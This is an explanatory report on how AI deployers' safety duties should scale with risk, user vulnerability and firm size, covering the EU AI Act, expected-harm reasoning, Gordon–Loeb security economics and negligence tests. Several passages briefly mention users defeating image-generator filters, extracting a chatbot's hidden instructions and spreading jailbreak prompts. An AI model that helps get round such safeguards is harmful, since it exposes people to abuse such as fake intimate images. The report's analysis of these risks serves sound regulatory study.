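# How the safety obligations of AI deployers should scale with risk, users and firm size

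## What deployers control and what "proportionate" means

A deployer is an organisation that uses an artificial intelligence system in its own product, service or decisions. Examples include a bank that screens loan applications with bought-in software and a shop with a chatbot on its website. The organisation that builds and supplies the system is the provider, called the developer in some American statutes. Both influence how the system affects people, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States are still deciding how much each must do to prevent harm.

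The common formula for deployers is that their safeguards should be proportionate. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as human review of decisions, an age check or a protocol for users in crisis. The formula doesn't specify what safeguards should be proportionate to. The obvious answer is the danger of the use, which depends partly on how vulnerable the users are. Legislators also consider the size of the firm, since a rule that costs a multinational almost nothing can cost a start-up the equivalent of a large part of its payroll.

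### The chain from provider to user

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers by what each does with an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority" for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes, so somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is a user, not a deployer.

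Many firms sit between these two roles. They build an application around a large laboratory's general model and sell it. The Act calls such a firm a "downstream provider". Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call it the "deployer" and keep "user" for the bank or insurer that uses the finished system. They also add the "recipient", whom the statutory definitions omit. This is someone who experiences the system's action but had no part in producing it, such as a rejected loan applicant.

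The AI supply chain is closer to a web, in which some organisations hold several roles at once. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts from 36 model providers and uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations. OpenAI is a research laboratory, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot, so a law that divides duties between provider and deployer changes little for it. The division matters much more to a firm that rents OpenAI's model, because providers and deployers know different things. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know the limits and failure modes of their models but not how people will use them. The firms that adapt the models are often smaller and less technically capable. The organisations at the end of the chain know their own use best but may never have heard of a flaw that a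 supplier found months earlier. This is partly due to commercial secrecy. In other cases the supplier does not know that it has created a risk, or the risk arises only when two suppliers' components are combined.

### What a deployer can change

A deployer chooses the system's purpose and audience. It writes the instructions the model receives before the user's first message, decides which data and tools the model can access, monitors its performance, and can have a person review its output before it takes effect. A retailer, for instance, can limit its assistant to questions about returns, cap the refunds it can issue without human approval, read the transcripts, and switch it off.

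The retailer can seldom alter the model. Providers state this division of control openly. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports on OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. By the company's account, OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within both. A deployer also cannot look inside the model to learn why it gave a bad answer. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a downstream firm that must explain each of its predictions. Because the firm cannot probe the upstream model as it would its own, it has to build its explanation from those its suppliers give, and the result can become less reliable as these accumulate.

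The duties that the AI Act places on deployers of high-risk systems, its strictest class of permitted uses, follow these limits closely, and none requires repairing a model. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions, monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it, and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. The deployer must also ensure that input data are relevant and representative and keep logs for at least six months, but only for data and logs under its control.

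Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, such as when an employer uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants. Since the amendments of July 2026, the original provider must then give the new provider technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence to that effect in the terms of supply can therefore leave the employer with a provider's obligations but without that help.

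In Recital 93 of the Act, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the EU legislators explain why deployers have duties even though they cannot change the model. Risks come from the way people use a system as well as from its design. Deployers are "best placed to understand" how the system will be used, and can spot dangers that the developers did not foresee, because they know the context and the people the system is likely to affect, "including vulnerable groups".

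The argument is sound for a hospital, which has its patients' records, but weaker for a website whose operator doesn't know who its users are. The operator is best placed to find out, but doing so costs money and sometimes reduces users' privacy, and the Act requires only some deployers to make a formal inquiry. According to the summary in Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems must write an assessment before first use. The assessment must name the categories of people likely to be affected and the specific harms they might suffer.

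How far responsibility should follow control is still disputed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording a downstream firm as owner of a system does not by itself make the firm responsible for layers it cannot control. Reed and colleagues would hold the organisation at the end of the chain primarily responsible, and the others responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The second view fits recital 93 better, because a deployer that cannot fix a model can still choose not to use it with fourteen-year-olds.

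### Expected harm, with and without an attacker

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It does not state how to combine them, and the definition leaves out the number of people exposed. Expected harm fills both gaps: it is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the people exposed. Take an assistant with 100,000 users a year and two ways to fail, with invented figures:

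- Wrong advice about a refund: 100,000 users × 1 in 100 × $20 = $20,000 a year.
- Dangerous advice in a medical emergency: 100,000 users × 1 in 1,000,000 × $10 million = $1,000,000 a year.

The rare failure carries fifty times the expected harm of the common one, but the deployer will rarely see it, since at these rates about nine years in ten pass without a case. A firm that sets its safeguards by the complaints it receives will therefore spend its money on refunds. The expected-harm calculation also has weaknesses, because it needs a price for a death or an injury and treats the one-in-a-million probability as known when in practice somebody has guessed it. It also ignores who bears the loss, so a small inconvenience for everybody and a catastrophe for one person can have the same expected harm.

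Each of the deployer's choices affects some term of this sum. Limiting the audience reduces the number of people exposed and may exclude those whom a mistake would harm most. Better instructions and human review lower the probability of harm. The deployer can also suspend the system to stop a failure from repeating.

The probability also depends on whether anybody is trying to cause the harm. Harm is adversarial when somebody deliberately attacks or misuses a system, as when a man words his prompts to get past an image generator's filters and make a fake nude picture of a colleague. The EU added a ban on such uses to the AI Act in 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) divides the duties by role. Providers whose systems could foreseeably produce such images need reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it, including measures against attempts to get round these safeguards. A deployer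 breaks the ban only if it uses a system to make such images.

Non-adversarial harm comes from ordinary use, without anyone intending it. For example, a lonely user might talk every night to a chatbot that agrees with everything he says, and over some months stop seeing his friends. Providers recognise this danger, and Anthropic, in its published constitution, asks its Claude models not to flatter people or foster reliance that isn't in their genuine interest.

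The AI Act's legal category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers both kinds. It includes any use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour, so it applies to the man with the image generator as well as a teenager who confides in a homework helper as if it were a therapist. A safeguard that works on one of them may be useless or even harmful for the other, because only the man will try another route when a filter stops him.

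### Duties before the harm, liability after it

A legislature can address expected harm by setting duties in advance or by letting injured people sue afterwards. The six-month rule on logs is a duty set in advance, so a deployer that deletes its logs early is in breach even if the system never hurt anyone. Under the second approach, the deployer chooses its own safeguards. In a negligence case, the court decides whether the deployer took reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible party would take given the likelihood and size of the harm and the cost of preventing it. Under strict liability, defendants must pay however careful they were. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components.

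Duties that apply before any harm occurs protect people who would never sue and people whom a bankrupt firm could not compensate. But legislators have to guess at the costs and dangers of thousands of deployments that nobody has described to them. A court can examine a single deployment and knows what went wrong, but only after the harm has occurred.

Colorado has moved from the first approach towards the second. Its AI Act of 2024 would have imposed a duty of care on developers and deployers to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement without that duty in May 2026, before the original law took effect. The new law applies from January 2027. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, it also drops the required impact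 assessments and risk-management programmes. It replaces joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole sum from any party at fault, with comparative fault, under which each party pays only its own share. Developers are liable only for uses that they intended, marketed or contracted for, so a deployer that invents a new use for a model may be the only one of the two liable for the harm it causes.

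### Three meanings of "proportionate"

Three deployments, all invented, will make the differences easier to see.

- **Deployment A** is a returns assistant run by a retailer with 60 employees. It answers questions about orders and arranges refunds. When it fails, a customer usually loses a little money or some time.
- **Deployment B** is a companion app, a chatbot built to keep people company over months or years. It has 2 million monthly users, some of them teenagers, and the firm behind it employs 12 people. It rents its model. Since the firm markets the app under its own name, the AI Act would probably treat it as a downstream provider as well.
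- **Deployment C** is a triage assistant in a large hospital group. It suggests how urgently each arriving patient needs a doctor, and a nurse sees the suggestion before anybody acts on it. The group has its own lawyers, engineers and clinical safety staff.

A safeguard can be called proportionate because it matches the danger of the use, because it does not destroy more benefit than the protection is worth, or because the firm can afford it. The European Union's amending regulation of 2026 uses the word in all three senses. It provides for "more proportionate" registration of systems that pose no significant risk, which is a judgement about danger. It describes the ban on fake intimate images as proportionate because the ban is narrow enough to spare free expression and lawful business, which is a judgement about the burden on the people restricted. It also requires providers to run their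 quality management in proportion to the size of the organisation. A small provider may therefore keep less documentation, but it must still meet the degree of rigour and the level of protection that the Act demands.

The benefit lost through a safeguard is the easiest of the three to overlook, because the people who lose it seldom complain to a regulator. Anthropic tells its models that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and treats excessive caution as a real drawback. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but the point also holds where nobody is selling anything. If the hospital group sets its triage assistant to mark every doubtful case as urgent, fewer heart attack patients will wait because of a wrong label. But more patients with minor complaints will join the urgent queue, and past some point the longer wait will put heart attack patients in more danger than the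 wrong labels did.

In Deployment B, the firm's resources are small relative to the danger. If one user in a thousand shows signs of a crisis in a given month, and a trained person needs fifteen minutes to review each case, the firm has 2,000 reviews to do a month. That is 500 hours of work, or roughly three full-time jobs, which is a quarter of the company's staff. The work amounts to less than one second per user per month, so the safeguard is trivial relative to the people at risk, but it is close to ruinous for the firm. Review would also reduce the app's benefit, since some users will stop confiding in it once they know that a stranger may read what they write, and those may be the users who have nobody else.

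Deployment A raises few such conflicts. The firm is fairly small, the harm is mostly small, and a cap on automatic refunds affects honest customers very little.

Which of the three should owe the most depends on the measure used. The hospital group can afford the most, and its assistant's worst single error may kill, though a nurse handles each suggestion before it affects the patient. The companion app's firm has the fewest staff, a fifth as many as the shop, but its product reaches the most people, with nobody to check what it tells them.

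## How much protection is worth paying for: the economics of security investment

The standard economic model of how much a firm should spend on protecting its data comes from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting scholars at the University of Maryland. It needs only the loss a successful attack would cause, the probability of such an attack, and an estimate of how far spending reduces that probability. Gordon and Loeb had customer lists and company websites in mind, but the same calculation works for an AI system that somebody might attack. It is harder to say whether the model suits harm that nobody intends.

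### The Gordon–Loeb model

Deployment B, the companion app with 2 million monthly users, stores transcripts of their conversations, which thieves might want for blackmail. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) describes this kind of risk with three numbers. The threat probability, t, is the chance that somebody attempts the theft in a given year. The loss, λ, is what a successful theft costs the firm, such as through cancelled subscriptions and legal settlements. The breach probability, v, is the chance that an attempt succeeds against the firm's existing protection.

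Take an invented example in which a firm has a 0.8 probability of being attacked in a given year (t), a successful attack would cost it $2.5 million (λ), and an attack has a 0.5 probability of succeeding under the firm's current security (v). Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm cannot influence whether it is attacked, so they combine t and λ into a potential loss, L = tλ, which here is $2 million. If the firm spends nothing more on security, its expected loss is vL, or $1 million a year.

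The firm can spend a further z dollars on security, which lowers the breach probability from v to S(z,v). Gordon and Loeb require that S equals v when z is zero, and that every extra dollar lowers it by a little less than the dollar before. No finite sum brings it to zero. The firm then chooses the z that maximises its expected saving minus its spending:

[v − S(z,v)]L − z

A firm should keep adding security as long as each extra dollar spent reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. The best amount, z*, is the point at which that reduction falls to exactly one dollar, or −S_z(z*,v)L = 1, where S_z is the rate at which S changes as z grows. If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the firm should spend nothing.

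An actual figure requires a formula for S, and Gordon and Loeb offer two. The first is

S(z,v) = v/(αz + 1)^β

where α (above zero) and β (at least 1) measure how productive the spending is. The condition for the optimum then becomes αβvL/(αz + 1)^(β+1) = 1, which gives

z* = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α

If α is 0.00001 and β is 1, the first $100,000 halves the breach probability. Then αβvL is 10, and z* is (√10 − 1)/0.00001, or about $216,000, which is 22% of the expected loss. Spending that amount lowers the breach probability from 50% to about 16% and leaves the firm $468,000 a year better off than spending nothing would. The firm accepts roughly one chance in six that the next attempt succeeds, because lowering the chance further would cost more than it would save.

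The second formula puts the spending in the exponent:

S(z,v) = v^(αz+1)

The same steps give z* = ln(−αvL ln v)/(−α ln v), where ln is the natural logarithm. With the same figures, the firm should spend about $279,000, or 28% of its expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb proved that under either formula the best spending always stays below vL/e, where e is about 2.718. This is the model's best-known result, a ceiling of about 37% of the expected loss. It follows from diminishing returns of a particular kind. Let r be the proportion by which one more dollar would lower the breach probability at the optimum, so that the condition for z* becomes r·S(z*,v)·L = 1. Under both formulas the earlier dollars were at least as effective in proportion, so by that point the spending has reduced the breach probability to v·e^(−rz*) or less. Combining the two statements gives

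z*/(vL) ≤ rz*·e^(−rz*)

and the right-hand side is never larger than 1/e, the value it takes when rz* is 1. The ceiling is a maximum and often a distant one. Under the first formula with β = 1, the best spending never exceeds 25% of the expected loss.

### Why the most exposed system may not deserve the most money

Under the first formula, a firm should spend more on a system the easier it is to attack. Under the second, spending rises with the breach probability for most of the range and then collapses, as the running example shows when only v changes.

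| Starting breach probability (v) | Expected loss (vL) | Best spending, first formula | Best spending, second formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $200,000 | $41,000 | $66,000 |
| 0.50 | $1,000,000 | $216,000 | $279,000 |
| 0.90 | $1,800,000 | $324,000 | $607,000 |
| 0.95 | $1,900,000 | $336,000 | $0 |

When the breach probability is 95%, the first $100,000 of spending halves it under the first formula. Under the second formula, the same spending lowers it only to about 90%, which saves $95,000 in expected losses, less than the amount spent. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company's plan to sell a division, when so many people already know about the plan that monitoring employees would hardly reduce leaks. The hidden instructions of a public chatbot might be a similar case if users have dozens of ways to extract them.

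A very exposed system can also warrant less spending because the first safeguards work so well. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a plain-language guide to the model by Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou, uses the example of an invented manufacturer that buys security in units of $1 million. The example assumes that spending reduces risk most where protection is worst. A database worth $100 million with a breach probability of 80% then receives $3 million, while an equally valuable one at 60% receives $4 million, because early spending on the first database removes nearly all the danger.

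So a regulator can't conclude that a deployer should spend more on defence just because its system is easy to attack. But the firm with a zero in the table still expects to lose $1.9 million a year, so it shouldn't just carry on as before. In the model, the firm can choose only how much to spend on defence. A real deployer can also stop storing the transcripts or withdraw the product, and it should consider those options when defence can't work.

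### Losses that fall on outsiders

The calculations so far leave out losses to the people whose transcripts the thieves read. Suppose a successful theft costs $10 million in total, of which the firm bears $2.5 million and its users bear $7.5 million, or less than $4 each. At a threat probability of 0.8, the potential loss to society is $8 million, and the firm's quarter of it is still $2 million. A firm that considers only its own losses therefore still spends $216,000. Putting the whole $8 million into the first formula gives z* = (√40 − 1)/0.00001, or about $532,000.

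The extra $316,000 would halve the remaining breach probability, from about 16% to about 8%. This would reduce the users' expected loss by $474,000 a year but the firm's by only $158,000. After subtracting the cost of the extra protection, society as a whole would gain $316,000, but the firm would lose $158,000.

Externalities are costs that a decision imposes on outsiders. Gordon, Loeb, Zhou and William Lucyshyn added them to the model in 2015. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that the extended model adds the loss to other organisations and individuals to the firm's private loss, and derives the socially best spending from the total. The 37% ceiling therefore applies to the expected loss of everyone affected. In the example, the ceiling rises from $368,000 to about $1.47 million, which is more than the firm's entire expected loss. A firm that caps its budget at 37% of its own expected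 loss would spend well under the $532,000 that its users need.

Firms seem to largely ignore losses to outsiders when deciding what to spend on security. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015), a report to the US Department of Homeland Security, found in interviews that senior executives gave these externalities little weight, if any. The report also examined Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase after major breaches. The companies raised their security spending at once, which suggests that they had been waiting for an incident. Such breaches often hurt the year's earnings but usually had no significant long-term financial effect. Four famous cases cannot show what firms in general do, but they give little reason to think that investors punish weak security for long.

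The incentive may be weaker still for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that private firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. It gives the example of people whose faces appear in fake intimate images. They suffer psychological and social harm, but may never have been customers of the firm whose system made the images. Competition can weaken the incentive further, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

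Better security at one firm can also harm others. If one companion app improves its security, a thief may attack another instead. Part of the first firm's saving is then another firm's loss, and firms may spend too much trying to be the less attractive target. The case for making deployers spend more is therefore strongest where the harm falls on users and bystanders, as in the example, and weaker where a safeguard mostly moves the attack elsewhere.

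### How a legal duty can close the gap

If the law makes the firm pay for its users' losses, the firm's own potential loss becomes $8 million and it will choose to spend $532,000 without being told to. Nobody in government needs to know α or β. The Hand formula, which some American courts use to judge negligence, similarly compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm. Liability works this way only if the victims sue successfully and the firm can pay.

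A duty set in advance avoids these difficulties. The law could require the firm to bring the breach probability down to 8%, with a fine for falling short. Since compliance costs the firm $158,000 a year more than it gets back, the expected fine must exceed that amount. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the actual fine must be more than $1.58 million. A subsidy would also work, but it would have to cover three-quarters of the firm's spending. The executives in the Homeland Security study preferred cost sharing, grants and tax relief to regulation, which is unsurprising because they would receive the money.

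Regulators often find it easier to prescribe safeguards than results, but prescribed safeguards can reduce security. Gordon and colleagues show that if a firm has a fixed security budget and already divides it in the best way, a rule that forces it to divide the money differently makes it less secure. If the firm was dividing the money badly, the rule may help or hurt, depending on whether the regulator has correctly identified the mistake. The rule raises security more reliably when the firm can increase its budget. A company of 12 people may well be unable to do that, and may pay for a compulsory audit with money it needed to repair a known flaw.

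A legal minimum also tends to become the amount of security that firms provide. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) extends the Gordon–Loeb model to a scheme in which Japan's economy ministry plans to rate firms' security from three stars to five. Buyers can see the stars, so an unrated firm loses business as the scheme spreads. Kanai and Matsuura assume that even three stars cost more than a firm would spend voluntarily, so any firm that joins does exactly what its rating requires. In their simulation, firms move up to four stars once about two-thirds of the market has adopted the scheme. But when three stars cost 50,000 units instead of 60,000, firms join earlier and then never move up, because the extra cost of four stars is larger. Kanai and Matsuura call this the "checkbox compliance trap" and expect it under compulsory schemes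 too, because a penalty for having no rating gives firms no reason to seek a higher one. They treat all firms as alike and chose several of the figures so that the ratings would compete with one another, so the simulation shows that the trap is possible but gives little evidence of how common it would be.

For the companion app, a minimum of $150,000 would change nothing, because the firm already spends $216,000 for its own reasons. A minimum of $300,000 would raise its spending to exactly $300,000. Stopping at the minimum does no damage if the legislator has set it near $532,000, but to do that the legislator must know a great deal about the firm's costs and its users' losses.

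AI deployers and their providers both have to decide how much to invest in safety, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models both decisions. One provider rents its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Either side can pay for more safety training, and the cost of accidents falls as the amount of safety data grows, along a curve mathematically identical to Gordon and Loeb's first formula. The deployers bear the cost of accidents through lost reputation or penalties. The provider benefits from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model, and it may invest too little because bargaining over the fee leaves it with only part of the value it creates. The deployers generally invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because each gains customers from its rivals by cutting its own costs.

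Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds firms' profits to the value that consumers get from what they buy, but leaves out harm to consumers from accidents. Deployers can therefore exceed the best level on that measure and still fall far short of what their users' safety would justify, so the result doesn't show that competition makes a legal duty unnecessary. In the same model, a minimum safety level for the provider or the deployers never reduces total protection, although a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market or persuade firms not to use the AI model. Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one deployer, in which weak regulation could lower safety. The two models differ in their assumptions about bargaining, competition and the cost of safety, so neither settles whether a modest legal minimum would help in a real market.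 Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks.

### When the 37% ceiling fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether their ceiling held for every formula that met their general conditions. Four years later Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. His formula starts from the idea that some threats can disappear completely if a firm pays enough:

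S(z,v) = v(1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and zero from there on

Here b is the price of complete protection. The best spending can reach at most ((k − 1)/k)^(k−1) of the expected loss. This fraction approaches 50% as k falls towards 2, and Willemson describes how to adjust the curve to satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions. Dropping a technical requirement about the curve's smoothness allows k to fall towards 1, and the fraction then approaches 100%.

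This is because when k is near 1, each dollar buys almost the same reduction as the one before until the danger is gone, so returns never fade to a point where the firm should stop. Many actual safeguards are even more abrupt. If deleting all transcripts overnight costs the companion app $900,000 a year in lost features and removes an expected loss of $1 million, the firm should do it, even though the cost is 90% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb warn that their result assumes no lumpy costs of this sort.

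Their attackers also never respond to what the firm does. Ebel and Mitra's *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (2023) adds an attacker who does. The defender moves first, then the attacker sees how likely each attempt is to succeed and decides how many to pay for. If an attempt costs c and a successful breach earns the attacker G, attacking stops being worthwhile once the chance of success per attempt falls to 1 − e^(−c/G). Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach that point the "price of deterrence".

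In one of their examples, the defender stands to lose $100,000 and the attacker to gain $70,000, at $3,500 an attempt. The attacker gives up when the chance of success falls to just under 5%. If the chance starts at 50%, the defender's best choice is to spend about $73,000 on deterrence. Under the original model, which treats one attack as certain, the best choice for the same system would be to spend about $12,500. As the starting chance changes, the best level of spending can jump between full deterrence, partial protection and nothing, and it can approach the entire potential loss. These results assume an attacker who weighs costs against gains and knows how strong the defence is, so they don't apply to a bored teenager who tries to break a chatbot for fun.

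*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models attacks that make further attacks more likely for a while, as happens when news of a flaw spreads. In the model, a firm that adjusts its spending after each attack does up to 15% better than one that keeps to the best constant rate, and firms that start with little protection gain the most. Attacks on chatbots seem likely to cluster in the same way, because one user can publish a prompt that defeats the safeguards and thousands can copy it within hours.

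Gordon, Loeb and Zhou have nevertheless kept their benchmark. Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) reports on a new paper in which they apply the model to attacks that use AI and advise that security budgets should generally not exceed 37% of expected losses. They also recommend that firms update their estimates as threats change and take externalities into account. The 37% ceiling is sound for safeguards with steadily shrinking returns. According to Ebel and Mitra, mathematicians have proved that it holds whenever each further dollar lowers the breach probability by no greater a proportion than the dollar before. Deleting the transcripts doesn't meet that condition, and neither does any other safeguard that works only once the firm has paid for all of it. The model also excludes catastrophic losses, so a deployer whose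 system could kill people should not use 37% as a reason to stop spending.

### What a deployer would need to know

To use the model, a firm has to know S, which describes how the breach probability changes as spending rises. Public data are far from sufficient to estimate it. Carfora and Orlando (2024), in *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics*, use a database of United States breaches from 2005 to 2019, compiled by the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which they consider the most complete public source. It contains only breaches that became public, and it gives the number of records exposed but not the money lost, so Carfora and Orlando have to estimate the losses with formulas from other studies. Such data give some indication of how often breaches happen and how large they are. They do not include what the victims had spent on security or how many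 attacks failed, and without those two facts nobody can calculate how much an extra dollar reduces the breach probability.

Researchers therefore rely on assumptions about S. Callegaro and colleagues take its parameters from earlier work that used synthetic data, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* concedes that there is "no absolute procedure" for learning how productive security spending is. Willemson sees no reason to think either of the original formulas describes any real case. Firms have trouble estimating even the simpler quantities. In the survey by Gordon and colleagues, companies of every kind had difficulty estimating the future cost of breaches, and finance chiefs were less confident about it than heads of information technology.

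An AI deployer is usually worse placed than these companies. Its product may be a year old, with no record of incidents, and the provider can make earlier measurements obsolete by changing the rented model. Its one advantage is that attacks on a chatbot are easy to imitate. A deployer can run a thousand hostile prompts before and after it adds a filter and count how many succeed, which gives two points on the curve for S. But the test is only as good as its prompts, and it doesn't measure how often real attackers will try or how much a successful attack would harm users.

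The optimal amount to spend is very sensitive to errors in these estimates. Under the first formula, the firm in the running example should spend $216,000 if α is 0.00001. It should spend $90,000 if α is ten times larger, meaning security is much more productive than the firm believed, and nothing if α is ten times smaller. A deployer that knows α only to within a factor of ten can hardly use the model to set a budget.

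The finding that the firm spends less than would be best for society is more robust. With users' losses included, the best spending at the same three values of α is $532,000, $190,000 and $1 million, in each case more than twice what the firm would choose. The gap is widest where security is least productive, because the firm's own share of the loss no longer justifies any spending there. A legislator who cannot estimate S therefore has good grounds for requiring more protection than such a firm would choose, but much weaker grounds for specifying the amount.

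## How courts and regulators have judged reasonable security

Legislators have mostly not specified how much protection firms must provide. They require firms to keep data "reasonably" or "appropriately" secure, and a court or regulator later decides, usually after a theft, whether a firm did enough. The reasoning in these decisions is much older than computers, and the leading cases concern barges, tugs and a coal mine.

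### Three tests older than data security

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether the owner of a sunken barge should bear part of the loss. The barge, the *Anna C*, was one of six that broke loose from a pier in New York harbour on 4 January 1944. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat. But the bargee, the man employed to look after her, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak and she sank with her cargo of flour.

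Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P × L. Hand put no figures into his formula. He reasoned that accidents were likely in a crowded wartime harbour and that keeping a man aboard during working hours was a fair requirement. He counted the man's loss of freedom as part of the burden, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The owner recovered only two-thirds of the damage from the sinking.

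Fifteen years earlier, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand had rejected the defence that everybody else was equally careless. Two tugs had lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey. Their captains would have heard the storm warnings on working radios, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Otherwise an industry could lower its own legal standard by neglecting precautions. Common practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but not a complete defence.

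British safety law is stricter about when cost can excuse leaving out a precaution. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the side of a mine roadway had collapsed and killed a miner. The Coal Board had to keep its roadways secure unless this was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith held that the Board had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a precaution only if that burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Board also had to prove the disproportion. The principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, comes from this ruling.

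The American and British tests lead to different results when a precaution costs somewhat more than it saves. Suppose the hospital group in Deployment C could have a second nurse check every doubtful suggestion from its triage assistant. The check would lower the annual chance of an avoidable death from 2% to 1%. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the check is worth $100,000 a year.

| Annual cost of the check | Hand formula | *Edwards* |
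|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | Required | Required |
| $250,000 | Not required | Probably required |
| $5 million | Not required | Not required |

The middle row is uncertain because British courts have never set the ratio of cost to benefit at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the principle, cites evidence given to the Sizewell B nuclear power station inquiry that put the ratio at 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. A cost of 2.5 times the benefit would be near the bottom of that range.

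A good reason for requiring gross disproportion is that the party that creates a risk usually also estimates it, and somebody else suffers if the estimate is too low. But a hospital that pays $250,000 to remove a 1% chance of death spends the equivalent of $25 million per life. If its budget is fixed, the same money might save more patients in another ward. The argument is stronger when the money would otherwise go to shareholders.

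### The scaling words in security rules

Data-security rules don't contain a formula. They list the considerations that should determine how much a firm does.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Words that scale the duty |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Safeguards Rule | US financial firms that banking regulators don't supervise, such as mortgage brokers | "appropriate to your size and complexity, the nature and scope of your activities", and the sensitivity of the information |
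| HIPAA Security Rule | US healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors | "size, complexity, and capabilities", "the costs of security measures", and the "probability and criticality of potential risks" |
| New York's SHIELD Act | Businesses that hold New Yorkers' private information | For small businesses, "appropriate for the size and complexity of the small business", its activities and the sensitivity of the information |
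| GDPR, Article 32 | Organisations that handle personal data under EU law | "a level of security appropriate to the risk", considering "the state of the art, the costs of implementation" and the processing itself |

The three American rules mention the size of the firm, but Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, doesn't. A small European firm therefore has to argue that a safeguard costs too much or that its activities pose limited risk. The SHIELD Act's flexible wording applies only to small businesses, defined as those with fewer than 50 employees, under $3 million in yearly revenue or under $5 million in assets. Other businesses must have a programme with elements that the Act lists. The Safeguards Rule exempts firms with few customers from some of its paperwork.

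None of the four rules ranks its considerations. This matters little for a small shop with harmless data or a large hospital with medical records, because size and sensitivity both support asking less of the shop and more of the hospital. The two conflict for the companion app in Deployment B, which has only 12 employees but holds private disclosures from 2 million people. A judge would have to decide how much to ask of it without guidance from the text.

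### From hotel passwords to unread alarms

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has no general data-security statute, so it relies on its power to prohibit "unfair" practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In the Third Circuit case *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), a hotel company challenged the FTC's use of this power to police data security.

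Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC said they took the card details of more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. It alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card numbers in readable text, and that one hotel used "micros" as both the user name and the password for remote access to its system, which was made by a company called Micros. Wyndham replied that nobody had told it which safeguards the law required.

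The Third Circuit held that the statute calls for a cost-benefit analysis, which includes the probability and size of the harm at a given level of security and what stronger security would cost consumers. A firm has fair notice if it can foresee that a court might find its conduct inadequate. The alleged facts easily met this standard, because the FTC accused Wyndham of having no firewalls at critical points, not just weak ones, and of still having none there after two break-ins. The court didn't decide whether Wyndham's security was unfair, and the parties settled later that year.

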